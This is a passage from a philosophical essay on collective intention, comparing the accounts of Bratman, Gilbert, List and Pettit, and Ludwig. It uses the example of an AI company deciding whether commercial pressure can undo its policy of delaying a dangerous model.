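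Suppose it takes at least eight of the ten testers to finish the safeguards within three months. The two large customers threaten to leave, and the executives move two testers to launch preparations. The remaining eight can still finish on time, but then one hears that the release will go ahead regardless and asks for a transfer. The other seven are as worried about biological weapons as before, but they can no longer reasonably intend that they finish on time. Some will start looking for other work, which makes the task more hopeless for those who stay.

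What the eighth tester heard would have the same effect whether or not it was true. A launch date in a colleague's calendar could also have that effect, even if somebody had entered it by mistake. Reassurance can spread in the same way. If the executives publicly turn down the two customers, the testers have a reason to expect the delay to last, and if the testers report steady progress, the executives have a reason to keep waiting. The sales staff need no such expectations and will comply until their manager withdraws their instructions.

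Ludwig doubts that a shared intention has to depend on mutual expectations. He argues that when the stakes are high, people may rationally intend to do something together even if they have little confidence that they will succeed or that each person's persistence depends on the others'. If they succeed, it is hard to deny that they acted together. A safety team of such people would be harder to discourage, because each would keep testing after colleagues began to leave, though seven of them would still need more than three months for the testing.

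## The view that members are bound by a joint commitment

On Bratman's account, sharing an intention does not by itself give the testers any claim on a colleague who walks out. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) argues that people who share an intention always owe it to one another to act on it, and that normally none of them can cancel it alone. If she is right, a shared intention to delay a release could bind a company's staff even after all of them had privately stopped wanting the delay.

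### How people commit themselves together

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts with the commitment one person makes by deciding something. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and criticises herself when she notices. Even if she chose the café on a whim, she has made a mistake, because she acted against a decision that she could have changed whenever she liked but had not.

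A joint commitment is one that two or more people impose on themselves together, so they can only lift it together. It takes effect once each of them has openly expressed a readiness to be committed with the others, and this is common knowledge. If Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she says yes, that is enough to commit them jointly. Neither has said "I will if you will", so the problem with Velleman's conditional intentions doesn't arise. A joint commitment doesn't require an explicit agreement either. In another of Gilbert's examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip.

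On this account, people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". That means they must act, as far as they can, like a single person who has the intention. The example company's staff would do this if the testers kept testing, the sales staff promised customers nothing before the summer and the lawyers wrote contracts to match. Gilbert denies that such a commitment creates a new centre of consciousness.

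### The hikers and the shoppers

Gilbert thinks that any account of shared intention must meet three criteria, and that accounts built from personal intentions meet none of them. According to her disjunction criterion, people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to carry it out. For example, Ned and Olive have planned to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned realises he won't manage it and decides to go only halfway, but puts off telling Olive. Olive has privately given up on the summit too. When they meet Pam and she asks how far they intend to go, Olive says they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true.

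Gilbert also accepts Bratman's point that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it, but she uses it against him. When Gina suggests going to the library that afternoon and Harry says "Sure", Gina can immediately tell somebody else that "we" intend to go. If their agreement is enough to make that true, its truth doesn't depend on what either of them privately intends.

The concurrence criterion is that, "absent special background understandings", nobody can change or cancel a shared intention, or release themselves from it, unless the others concur. For example, Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to do some shopping, and halfway there Queenie announces that she is not going any further. Rom will probably think that she can't just decide that, and would explain simply that they are on their way to the shops. He would have reacted differently if she had asked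 whether he minded. Queenie is able to stop walking, but she can't make stopping faultless just by deciding to do it. People can drop a personal intention without asking anyone, so Gilbert doubts that any set of personal intentions could amount to a shared one. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, considers this the real difference between her account and Bratman's, which otherwise make much the same demands on people.

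The obligation criterion is that each person owes it to the others to do their part. Before Queenie stopped, she had slowed down, and when Rom asked her with mild reproach to hurry up, she said "Sorry!" In apologising, she took for granted that Rom had the standing to rebuke her, meaning the authority to do so as someone to whom she owed the walk. An armed robber can order you to hand over your money, but lacks the standing to demand it. Having standing doesn't always justify using it. If a rebuke would make Queenie seriously ill, Rom should keep quiet, though he would still have the standing to rebuke her.

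Gilbert says Rom has this standing because he helped to impose the commitment on both of them, so in a sense Queenie's walking already belongs to him as well as to her. Bratman would explain any obligation here by a moral principle, such as that people should meet expectations they have deliberately created. Gilbert replies that this would show only that Queenie morally ought to keep walking, not that Rom can demand it as his due.

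### Whether an intention remains

The example of the hikers is the least convincing of the three. In *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's book of the same name, Seumas Miller objects that Ned and Olive no longer intend to reach the summit once both have given up on it. They may still have an obligation to go there, because they haven't called off their agreement.

Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, sharpen the objection with a case about a wartime bridge. Every volunteer publicly agrees to build the bridge but is secretly a conscientious objector. They lose equipment and mix the concrete wrongly, and the bridge never gets finished. An official who discovered this would surely report that the volunteers did not share an intention to build it. Gilbert could reply that they were never really ready to commit themselves, so Kopec and Miller alter the story.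 The volunteers now start out sincere and turn against the war later, and the official's report still seems true.

If all of a company's staff are secretly working to release a model, it would be odd to tell a regulator that the company intends to delay it. But a colleague could still fairly accuse those staff of breaking their joint commitment to delay. Gilbert's account may therefore describe what people owe one another better than what they intend.

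Kopec and Miller also argue that people can share an intention without a joint commitment. In their example, a shop manager tells two strangers that each will win a $500 gift certificate if they can fetch the ingredients for an ice cream sundae within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can discuss it, and they sprint in opposite directions. They are acting together, but if one of them wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have no standing to rebuke her. Gilbert could insist that the other would have that standing. She relies on how people ordinarily think about such cases, but the surveys in *Intuitions about joint commitment* produced no evidence that people regard commitment as essential to joint action. The same paper concludes that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, which is as much a problem for the sundae example as for the example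 of the hikers. In any case, colleagues who adopt a written policy are much more like people making an agreement than like these strangers.

### Plunderers, circles and storms

Bratman objected that some shared intentions create no obligations because the activity is immoral. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a pillager and a lazy plunderer are raiding a village, and the pillager isn't entitled to complain about the plunderer's slacking because neither of them should be there. Gilbert replies that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones, so the pillager has standing to complain but shouldn't, and the plunderer shouldn't give in. She says something similar about a person who agrees to a game of tennis because the other player has threatened to blow up their house. Her position is consistent, but it means that joint commitment does not favour safety. If the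 example company's staff had committed themselves to launching by spring, they would have the same standing to rebuke a tester who delayed the launch because of the danger.

Raimo Tuomela, Deborah Tollefsen and Hans Bernhard Schmid have objected that Gilbert's account is circular. If people create a joint commitment by expressing their readiness together, they already seem to be acting together, which on her account requires an earlier joint commitment. They might avoid this by expressing readiness separately, as long as everyone knows that the others have done so, but Miller points out that it is then unclear how the commitment arises, because telling someone that you are ready to commit doesn't usually commit you. Smith compares a joint commitment to having promised. Nobody expects a philosopher to say what a promise is made of, only how people make one, and Gilbert can say that people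 make a joint commitment by agreeing to do something. Miller would respond that the agreement then explains the obligations by itself. This disagreement matters little for a company whose staff really had agreed to a policy.

Many philosophers also think it is too strict to bar people from withdrawing alone. Roth has suggested that each participant might be entitled to revise the plan when circumstances change, and that the others must accept this unless they think it is a mistake. In *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, Andersen and Andersen defend Gilbert by distinguishing between rescinding a commitment, which requires everyone's agreement, and dissolving it, which doesn't. In their example, Alex, Brian and Corinne agree to make lasagne at Brian's house, but a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. Brian is then morally obliged to waive his right to rebuke the other two for staying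 at home. When they stay at home, the commitment dissolves because he has nobody to cook with. If Alex and Corinne had a storm-proof vehicle, they would still have to go.

If the example company can borrow money or cut other spending, losing a fifth of the year's revenue is not like the storm. But its executives will be tempted to describe an expensive delay as impossible. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, notes that saying you can't go on is a powerful way to head off objections, "whether used honestly or not".

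### From two walkers to a company

The 2009 paper deliberately leaves out cases in which one person has authority over another. Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, extends the account to such cases and to large groups. Members of a large population can be jointly committed even if each knows only a few of the others. Newcomers can sign on later if they and the existing parties express their readiness. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation* explains that a series of actions over time can express this readiness without words. An engineer might sign on to a policy by reading it and then following it in their work.

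In what Gilbert calls the basic case, everyone expresses readiness for the particular commitment. In a non-basic case, the members have already committed themselves to letting some person or body make commitments for them all. She imagines a group that has accepted Rex as the person who sets its goals. Rex can then commit the group to something that some members have never heard of, possibly including members who voted against him.

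The example company's policy could be a basic commitment if everyone there had openly committed themselves to delaying dangerous models. A single tester could then keep the policy in force by refusing to agree to a change, but few junior employees would believe they had that power. More plausibly, the staff accept the three executives' authority to set policy, and the executives adopted this one on everyone's behalf. Employees who have never read the policy would still owe it to one another to comply, but they would have given the executives most of their say in it.

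Authority to make a commitment probably includes some authority to undo it. Gilbert imagines that Jim has told Jack to decide where they go, and Jack announces that they will stop in five minutes. It would be strange if Jack then needed Jim's permission to change that to ten. But Gilbert adds that people give such authority "within certain limits", so whether the executives can drop the safety policy depends on what authority the other members accepted.

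### Employment contracts and amendment clauses

What they accepted may count as one of the special background understandings that the concurrence criterion allows. In a variant of the shopping trip, Queenie gets Rom to agree before they set out that she can stop whenever she likes. Such an understanding can also be unspoken. When Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along chatting, both take it for granted that either can stop at any time.

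An employment contract is partly an understanding of this kind. It normally lets staff resign after giving notice, so a tester who gives notice doesn't wrong the others as Queenie wronged Rom. It also normally requires staff to follow reasonable instructions. Executives could treat this as advance consent to any change of plan, but that seems to stretch it too far, because staff can agree to do different work without agreeing that the company may abandon its safety policy. Suppose a recruiter told some engineers that the company holds back dangerous models, and they replied that this was why they were joining. The contract may still oblige them to obey a new instruction or leave, but they could fairly say that they never agreed to the change in policy behind it.

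An amendment clause, the part of a policy that sets out who may change it and how, is a clearer case. Suppose the example company's policy let the executives amend it by majority vote after giving the staff their reasons. Everyone who accepted the policy would then have concurred in advance with any change made that way. A head of safety who lost the vote could accuse the other two executives of bad judgement but not of breaking a commitment. If the chief executive changed the policy without a vote, the head of safety could accuse the chief executive of both. But executives who add such a clause after their customers threaten to leave can't claim that anybody had already agreed to it, unless their general authority covered such additions.

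Some clauses might allow changes at any time and for any reason. Bratman describes a similar case in which two people enjoy singing duets but each publicly reserves the right to change her mind. He thinks they share an intention without obligations, while Gilbert thinks they have made a side agreement to act as if they had no obligations. On either view, neither singer could complain if the other stopped. Similarly, staff who had accepted such a clause could not complain if the executives dropped the policy.

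### Who could complain about a release

The example company has a collective intention to delay, in Gilbert's sense, if the executives openly committed themselves to the policy and the staff accepted their authority to do so. Who can change that intention is less clear. The executives decide on releases by majority vote, but a right to decide on releases doesn't obviously include a right to waive the policy that governs them. If two executives vote to release the model while the policy stands, the head of safety and the testers have the standing to rebuke them. If the two first vote to repeal the policy, whether that standing remains depends on whether the others had accepted that a majority could repeal it.

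Customers and officials, unlike staff, are not parties to the joint commitment. Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, gives the example of friends sharing a pizza. Each friend owes the others a fair share of the bill, but only the group owes the restaurant the full price. The waiter can complain if the group pays too little, but not about which friend was stingy. Similarly, an official who relied on the policy could complain to the company about the release, but only colleagues could complain about the head of finance's vote. So even if the staff all agreed to drop the policy, the company could still be in breach of its obligation to the official.

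Commercial pressure can't end a joint commitment just by changing people's minds, even if every employee comes to want the release. But once nobody privately supports the commitment, the members can easily agree to cancel it. Ned and Olive are still committed to reaching the summit only because neither has admitted to being tired. Once one of them does, the other will gladly agree to turn back, and they will have properly cancelled the plan. Three executives who had all lost faith in the policy could do the same in a single meeting. A joint commitment offers more protection when people disagree, because anyone who still wants the delay can refuse to agree, unless they have already agreed to abide by a majority vote.

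Even then, refusing to concur makes the release a wrong but does not prevent it. Smith observes that a joint commitment, like a promise, affects what people do only through their beliefs and memories about it. If the chief executive orders the release on a Friday without a vote, the head of safety can object that this was not the chief executive's decision to make. The objection may be correct, but the model may still reach customers by Monday. Fear of rebuke might have stopped the chief executive, but a fifth of the year's revenue could outweigh it, and colleagues who own shares may prefer to say nothing. New recruits who have never heard of the policy won't know there is anything to object to.

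The release does not necessarily end the commitment. According to Andersen and Andersen, Gilbert holds that after a breach, the remaining parties can generally decide whether the commitment continues. The head of safety and the testers could therefore still insist that the company hold back the next model that crosses the danger threshold.

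## The view that a company is an agent with intentions of its own

On Gilbert's account, the example company's staff are committed to acting like a single person who intends to delay. Other philosophers think that a well-organised company really is a single agent, and that "we will delay release" can express the company's own intention. If they are right, the company could intend to delay even if most of its staff wanted a release and had made no promises to one another.

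### From French to List and Pettit

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can have intentions because they have internal decision structures. Such a structure consists of a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. At the example company, a majority vote of the three executives counts, but a remark by the head of finance over lunch does not. French thought such a structure lets a company act for its own reasons, and concluded that companies are moral persons. Critics replied that the official chart often has little to do with how people in a company actually make decisions.

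Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* is now the standard defence of the view. They first ask what makes anything an agent, and then whether a group could be one. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions: an agent has beliefs, or at least internal states that represent how things are; it has goals; and it can act on its surroundings to achieve those goals in light of those beliefs. These conditions don't mention consciousness, so even a thermostat can meet them in a minimal way. Anyone who agrees with Searle that only conscious beings have minds will reject the argument at this point.

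### Sunflowers, robots and rescuers

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains why having a goal isn't enough to make something an agent. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it would be odd to call it an agent. Pettit compares it with a simple robot that stands fallen objects upright on a table. The robot counts as an agent because it pursues its goal flexibly, detecting whether a cup or a bottle is on its side and adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape and distance.

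Groups can lack this flexibility even when their members cooperate. Suppose some strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, much as Bratman describes, but we can't tell from how they are organised what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for making new plans, so there is usually an answer to what it would do in circumstances it hasn't met, even if some of its staff have changed by then.

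A policy on a website is therefore not enough to give the example company an intention to delay. Its next model might help novices attack computer networks rather than make biological weapons, or the worrying test results might arrive the evening before the launch. The company has the goal its policy describes if it would still find a way to hold the model back in these cases, but not if it delays only when a launch is already running late.

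### Members who go along unwillingly

Ants in a colony also pursue goals together, but each ant does its part more or less mechanically. Pettit thinks people can form a group agent only by acquiescing, which means doing what the group requires of them and accepting that others will do the same.

This acquiescence must be intentional, but only in a weak sense. A climber who knows a mountain is dangerous intentionally risks their health, even though they regret the risk. Similarly, an employee who cares only about their wages still acts for the company intentionally if they foresee that their work will contribute to what the company does. The employee may also have had little choice. Pettit's example is a worker who signs up because the alternative is starvation, and who does so unwillingly if the terms are exploitative. That worker is as much a member of the group as an enthusiastic founder.

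The account can therefore easily include the indifferent workers who were a problem for Bratman's. The example company's sales staff may resent the delay and hope it fails, but they help the company carry it out by telling customers to wait. If they secretly gave the two largest customers early access, they would no longer be acquiescing, and the company would be less able to do what it intended.

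### A voice for the group

The members of a group need something to go along with, and Pettit starts with Hobbes's single representative, a spokesperson who says what the group wants and believes and gives the members their tasks. When the spokesperson announces that the group intends to delay, the announcement creates that intention rather than reporting an existing one, because the members have accepted that they will act on it. The spokesperson can also make commitments to outsiders on the group's behalf.

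Pettit concedes that a group with a single dictator may be just a powerful individual with obedient followers. Hobbes's alternative is majority rule, but Pettit and List argue that a group that follows the majority on every question can end up with beliefs and plans that no agent could consistently act on.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the test results for the example company's new model are less clear than before. The policy requires a delay if and only if the model crosses the danger threshold and the safeguards fall short. All three executives accept this rule, but they disagree about the facts. The head of safety thinks both conditions are met. The chief executive thinks the model crosses the threshold but the safeguards are good enough. The head of finance thinks the safeguards fall short but the model doesn't cross the threshold.

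| | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards fall short? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chief executive | Yes | No | No |
| Head of finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because a different pair of executives forms the majority in each column. If the company votes on the two conditions and lets the policy determine the outcome, it delays the model, although two of its three executives oppose the delay. If it votes directly on the delay, it releases the model, although majorities think that the model crosses the threshold and that the safeguards fall short. Pettit calls the choice between these methods the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had identified in courts with several judges.

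Inconsistent majority views don't always matter. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station asking three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of one of two regular programmes. Most say yes, but most also want to keep the first programme, and most want to keep the second. The station may find this unhelpful, but the viewers don't need to resolve the inconsistency, because they aren't trying to do anything together.

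The executives have a company to run, so they can hardly tell the safety team that the safeguards are inadequate for such a dangerous model, tell the sales team to launch it, and tell officials that the policy is still in force. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with purposes faces this kind of pressure and has to make its views consistent as a group, even if that means departing from its members' views. The problem can also build up slowly. The company might vote on the threshold in March and on the safeguards in April, then find in May that those votes commit it to a delay that most of its executives oppose.

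Switching to a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, roughly, any procedure that settles each question using only members' views on that question can produce inconsistent results. Pettit's solution is to check each new vote against earlier ones. The executives could do this themselves by holding a provisional vote on each question and, if it conflicts with their earlier votes, discussing which one to reject. They could also leave the check to a separate committee.

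In the example, the vote against delay conflicts with the first two votes. To make the company's views consistent, the executives can accept a delay, or decide that the company's position is that the model does not cross the threshold or that the safeguards are adequate. Each option would give the company a view that two of its three executives had rejected. The company can't consistently copy the majority on every question, which is why Pettit says a group agent has to make up its own mind.

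A group can even do something that all its members oppose. In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) imagines three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from Chicago's airport. They agree to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each of them thinks it fails a different test, so nobody favours the train. But on each test, two of the three think the train passes, so if they vote on each test separately, they will take it. If its policy had a third condition, the example company could delay a model in the same way, against the judgement of all three executives.

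Moen points out that executives who foresaw this might vote tactically to avoid it. The argument therefore applies best to companies where people report their findings honestly even when they dislike the consequences.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Another argument for group agents concerns responsibility. In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry bound for Dover, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its doors open and capsized, killing almost two hundred people. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* reports that the judge who led the inquiry singled out three crew members for blame but also accused the ferry's owners of "staggering complacency". A coroner's jury later returned verdicts of unlawful killing for 187 of the dead (Spooner, 1995).

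There was some individual blame, but List argues that it fell well short of the harm. The inquiry had found carelessness throughout the company, yet the law required a liable individual, and nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. If the company was an agent in its own right, it could bear the rest of the responsibility. *Responsibility Incorporated* adds that individual members may have excuses that the company does not.

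Something similar could happen at the example company. Suppose it releases the model, and somebody uses it to make a weapon. The tester honestly reported the results of a flawed test. The chief executive relied on the report, and the head of finance relied on the chief executive. The head of safety asked for a second test and was outvoted. Each of them has at least a partial excuse, but the company could have paid for the second test and waited.

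List warns that when individuals cannot be blamed for all of a harm, this does not prove that a group can be blamed for the rest. Suppose a crowd that nobody could have foreseen forms in a town centre and causes a stampede, and people are hurt although nobody did anything wrong. It would be silly to blame "the pedestrians" as a body just to have someone to blame. An individualist could say that the ferry disaster was similar, or that the courts should have looked harder at the managers who tolerated bad procedures.

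List therefore asks what would make any agent fit to be held responsible. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on those judgements, have access to the relevant information, and have control over what it does. A company can plausibly meet these conditions, since the example company's executives can vote on whether a release would be wrong, order tests and withhold the model. Pettit's shorter argument, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, is that companies are conversable, which roughly means that others can reason with them, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do.

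These arguments rest on the premise that companies are agents, so they can't persuade someone who denies it. But they show why it matters whether companies are agents. If the example company is one, someone harmed by the release can blame it for breaking its policy, even if every individual involved has a good excuse.

### Whether the members' own wishes explain everything

Roth doubts that the discursive dilemma reveals a group mind. He asks why the three colleagues get on a train that each of them thinks they should avoid. They may each want the group to stick to its decisions, perhaps because it would otherwise never get anything done. If so, their own wishes explain why they board the train. The group seemed to have a mind of its own only because the table left out one of the things its members wanted. Similarly, the chief executive of the example company may go along with this delay,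 despite opposing it, because they want the company to follow its policies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this objection relies on strong assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality. List and Pettit already accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members think and do, so they would expect to find the members' motives behind them. Finding those motives doesn't show that the group has no attitudes, just as explaining a person's thoughts by the activity of brain cells doesn't show that the person has no thoughts. A general wish for consistency doesn't determine which of the three votes the executives should reject. Once the executives have chosen, engineers can work from the company's official position without knowing their motives.

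These replies show that a group can be an agent even if we can explain its behaviour in terms of individuals, but they don't answer Moen's point that such an explanation may be all we need. Outsiders seldom know enough about a company's executives to explain its behaviour this way, though, so they may still find it more useful to ask what the company is trying to do.

Roth raises a second problem, about what it takes for a group to intend anything. An intention is supposed to settle what to do, but Pettit has said that each member decides whether to act in the group's name or in their own. If so, a company's decision to delay a release hardly seems to settle anything, because the engineer who controls the release can still treat whether to delay as an open question.

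It doesn't help much to say that the company can predict someone will comply. Suppose a university department decides to tell its chair to reconsider a hiring decision, and the person it chooses to deliver the message forgets. The department has failed to follow through, which is different from making a bad forecast. Roth suggests that a group can have intentions only if its members act on them directly, as people normally act on their own earlier decisions, unless something gives them reason to think again. This standard is demanding but sensible for companies.

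### How a group could become an agent

Townsend objects to Pettit's account of how group agents begin. On that account, people turn themselves into a group agent by reasoning as a group and correcting inconsistencies in their collective views. But it seems only an agent can reason, so the group would apparently have to be an agent already.

Pettit answers that the first steps require only individuals acting together, like the rescuers on the beach. They can jointly set some goals, agree on procedures for forming judgements, and decide who will act on them. Townsend replies that people can't intend to do this in the way Pettit needs. Nobody can intend to find something out by accident, because taking steps to find it out would make the discovery deliberate. Townsend thinks that members similarly can't intend to perform the role of reasoning for a group, because in that role they are parts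 of the group's machinery and don't act as independent agents.

This seems to exaggerate how much people give up. When the three executives discuss which vote to reject, they weigh reasons, argue and may change their minds. They are deciding what the company's position should be, and they could intend to do that before the company existed. Founders do something similar when they sign a company's first documents and agree on how its board will vote.

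Townsend's own proposal is more helpful: a group might become an agent partly because other people treat it as one. Similarly, to become a good chess player, someone has to earn the recognition of other players they regard as good, and thinking of themselves as good is not enough. Companies get plenty of this recognition, since customers sign contracts with them and courts let them sue. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* comes close to this idea in arguing that, in practice, only evidence of a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent. If Townsend is right, officials who treat a company's safety policy as a promise may be helping to make the company an agent that can make promises.

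### Outvoted executives and departed authors

On this view, the example company has a collective intention to delay if its accepted procedures commit it to the delay, its staff cooperate, and it would adjust its plans to withhold the model. The intention can exist even if most of the executives would rather release the model, as the dilemma shows. It can also outlast the people who wrote the policy, because a group agent keeps updating its beliefs and goals as its members come and go. The 400th recruit tipped the balance of opinion and so ended the commitment on the summative view, but makes no difference here unless recruits stop cooperating.

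Whoever speaks for the company under its procedures can change the intention. If the three executives have the authority to amend the policy by majority vote, the chief executive can't change it alone, even by announcing a change to the press. A chief executive who ordered the model's release would then be one person trying to override the company, though the attempt might succeed if the staff obeyed. If the staff routinely obeyed such orders, the chief executive would in effect have become the one who speaks for the company.

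### Revising the goal or the findings

Commercial pressure can't end the company's intention just by making individuals wish for a release. But being an agent doesn't make a company cautious. It will normally have several goals, and profit may matter most. Suppose the example company adopted its policy mainly to gain customers' trust. If keeping the policy threatens a fifth of the year's revenue, a company that reasons well may conclude that the policy no longer serves its purpose. It can then drop the policy without being inconsistent.

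The check for consistency doesn't protect the policy either. When the executives' votes conflict, they could resolve this by rejecting one of the votes or by repealing the rule that makes the votes conflict. If they repealed the rule, the company could accept that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are poor, and still release it without being inconsistent.

A less conspicuous way to end the delay is to change the company's findings. If the executives vote on the two conditions, each passes by only two votes to one, so changing any one of the four "yes" votes to a "no" could end the delay. Suppose the chief executive thinks the model only just crosses the threshold. In tests, novices using the model made some progress towards a weapon, but it is debatable whether the model gave them real help. After a call from the two largest customers, the chief executive looks at the results again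 and decides that it didn't. The company now officially believes that its model is below the threshold, so its policy no longer requires a delay.

Unlike Moen's tactical voters, the chief executive may be sincere. People often judge borderline evidence differently when one answer would be very bad for them. The policy remains in force and the company can say it has complied, so outsiders who watch only for amendments will miss what has happened. They would need to see the test results and know whether the executives would have interpreted them the same way before the customers called.

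## The view that a company's intention is whatever its procedures produce

A group agent in List and Pettit's sense has to keep its beliefs and goals consistent. Bratman's 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency* requires much less. He argues that an organisation has an institutional intention to do something when its accepted procedures have produced that result, as when the example company's executives vote for a policy of delay. Bratman's account of small groups doesn't fit organisations whose members come and go and are mostly strangers to each other. He means the new theory to cover organisations as different as universities, city councils and small businesses, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Books in Brief*.

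### What makes something a company's procedure

Bratman starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. A group has a rule only if its members regularly behave in a certain way and endorse that behaviour as a standard, which they use to guide themselves and to criticise anyone who departs from it. Regular behaviour without this endorsement may be only a habit. Executives might always meet on a Tuesday, for example, but not mind moving to a Wednesday. If the chief executive released a model without a vote and colleagues protested, that would suggest the company has a rule about voting. Bratman explains members' endorsement of a standard as a kind of shared intention to keep to it.

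A social rule of procedure is a rule for settling other questions, such as which further rules apply or who has authority over what. Hart's best-known example is a legal system's test for what counts as valid law. A company will have many such rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* explains that Bratman doesn't require one rule above all the others. The rules must be consistent and fit together, so that if a drug company uses one procedure to decide to make penicillin, it uses another to decide how to advertise penicillin.

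Not everyone has to endorse the rules. Bratman distinguishes a kernel of people who intend that they all follow a rule from a penumbra of people who comply for other reasons, such as fear of punishment. At the example company, the kernel for the voting rule might be the executives and a few dozen managers. A salesperson who thinks the votes are a waste of time, but would be fired for ignoring them, is in the penumbra. Roth (2023), reviewing the book, asks why Bratman still needs shared intentions if so many members are only coping with rules that others uphold. A theory that explained everyone's compliance in the same way would be simpler, but it might obscure the difference between people who would object to a skipped vote and people who would not care. That difference matters a lot when a powerful person wants to skip one.

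### From a vote to an intention

Bratman counts the result of a procedure as an intention because it functions as one. After the executives vote for a delay, staff look for ways to achieve it, such as booking more test time, and stop pursuing plans that conflict with it, such as a spring launch. In *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, he says that such intentions require "neither corresponding shared intention nor a dense, holistic institutional subject". On this view, the company can intend the delay even if its staff do not share that intention and it has no unified mind.

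His example is a medical supply company that intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, some to keep promises to donors and others to comply with the law. The company can intend to send the supplies without deciding which of these is its reason.

A vote establishes an organisation's intention only if it meets further conditions, which *Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown, 2025) sets out. The result must be consistent with the organisation's other decisions, unless a recognised rule for settling conflicts permits the inconsistency. It must also tend to shape what people go on to think and do, and members must not disagree too much about the relevant facts or about how to carry it out. Suppose the example company's safety procedure produces a decision to delay, its sales procedure produces a spring launch date, and no rule determines which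 prevails. The company then seems to intend neither. Its sales department could therefore undo the intention to delay without anybody reopening the safety policy.

### Speaking through a proxy

Outsiders learn nothing from a vote until somebody announces it. Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, explains how one person's words can count as a company's announcement. He compares a spokesperson to someone with power of attorney to sell your house while you are abroad. When they sign the papers, you have sold the house. They are your proxy and have what he calls a status role, a function that a person has only because the relevant people accept that they have it. A bottle top can similarly serve as a pawn in chess if both players treat it as one, but a person with a status role must also accept the role and use their own judgement in it.

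A spokesperson's words count as the company's because the company and its audience both treat them that way. Press releases and web pages work similarly, although the audience usually doesn't see who approved them. Such an announcement is meant to commit the company to act on it, whatever its members privately believe. A spokesperson who thinks a delay is pointless can therefore announce it without lying.

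Ludwig argues that anyone who accepts a job, even a lowly one, tacitly accepts the organisation's other roles, whether or not they know what those are. The "we" in a published safety policy would then include an engineer who joined last month, had no say in who speaks for the company, and may not have read the policy.

### Whether the company itself acts

Ludwig still denies that the company is an agent. He thinks its members are the agents of whatever it does through its proxies, even when the membership changes completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, the US Supreme Court is the group of everyone who is ever a member of it, and what the court does at any time is what the justices at that time do.

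He does allow that a company can "intentionally" announce a policy that most of its staff had no part in. The staff did not share an intention to adopt that particular policy, though they may have shared an intention that the company adopt suitable policies through its executives. In what he calls the organisational sense, the company announced the policy intentionally because the people with the power to make policy did so deliberately, through an approved procedure. This is close to Bratman's institutional intention, and the two philosophers would often agree about when to say that a company intends something.

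Bratman and Ludwig disagree about who is acting. Bratman thinks the company acts, and that many of its members are not acting together. On his theory, a salesperson who complies with the delay under protest works for a company that intends the delay. On Ludwig's theory, the salesperson is one of the agents of the delay.

Both views can explain how a policy lasts after the people who wrote it have left, but Roth points out a problem for Bratman's. If new staff never shared an intention with the old staff, the old staff can't criticise them for acting inconsistently with it. The new staff may only be coping with rules they inherited. A retired head of safety at the example company could not then accuse the new executives of abandoning an intention they had shared.

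### A policy that nobody follows

Suppose the executives adopt the policy by a proper vote, publish it, and never look at it again. Nobody tests for dangerous uses, the sales team promises firm launch dates, and every model comes out on time. It would be odd to say that the company intends to delay dangerous models just because the right procedure once produced a policy of doing so. Bratman's account doesn't imply this, because the policy doesn't shape what anyone thinks or does. If the staff ignored *all* the executives' votes, the company wouldn't even have a rule about voting, since there would be no regular practice of following one.

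If no model has come near the danger threshold, the policy has never applied and is harder to judge. People may still be disposed to follow it if it ever does apply. Outsiders can't observe this disposition directly, but they can check whether the safety team has money for the tests and whether contracts with customers allow a delay.

Ludwig treats an unfollowed policy as a question of sincerity. A group's announcement is insincere if the group is not committed to acting on it at the time. His example is tobacco companies that publicly denied that smoking causes cancer while basing official decisions, including how to undermine the research, on the opposite belief. The public could still hold them to account because they had announced a position and presented themselves as committed to it. Similarly, officials could fairly complain that the example company had said it would delay, even if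 it never intended to.

### An announcement that nobody approved

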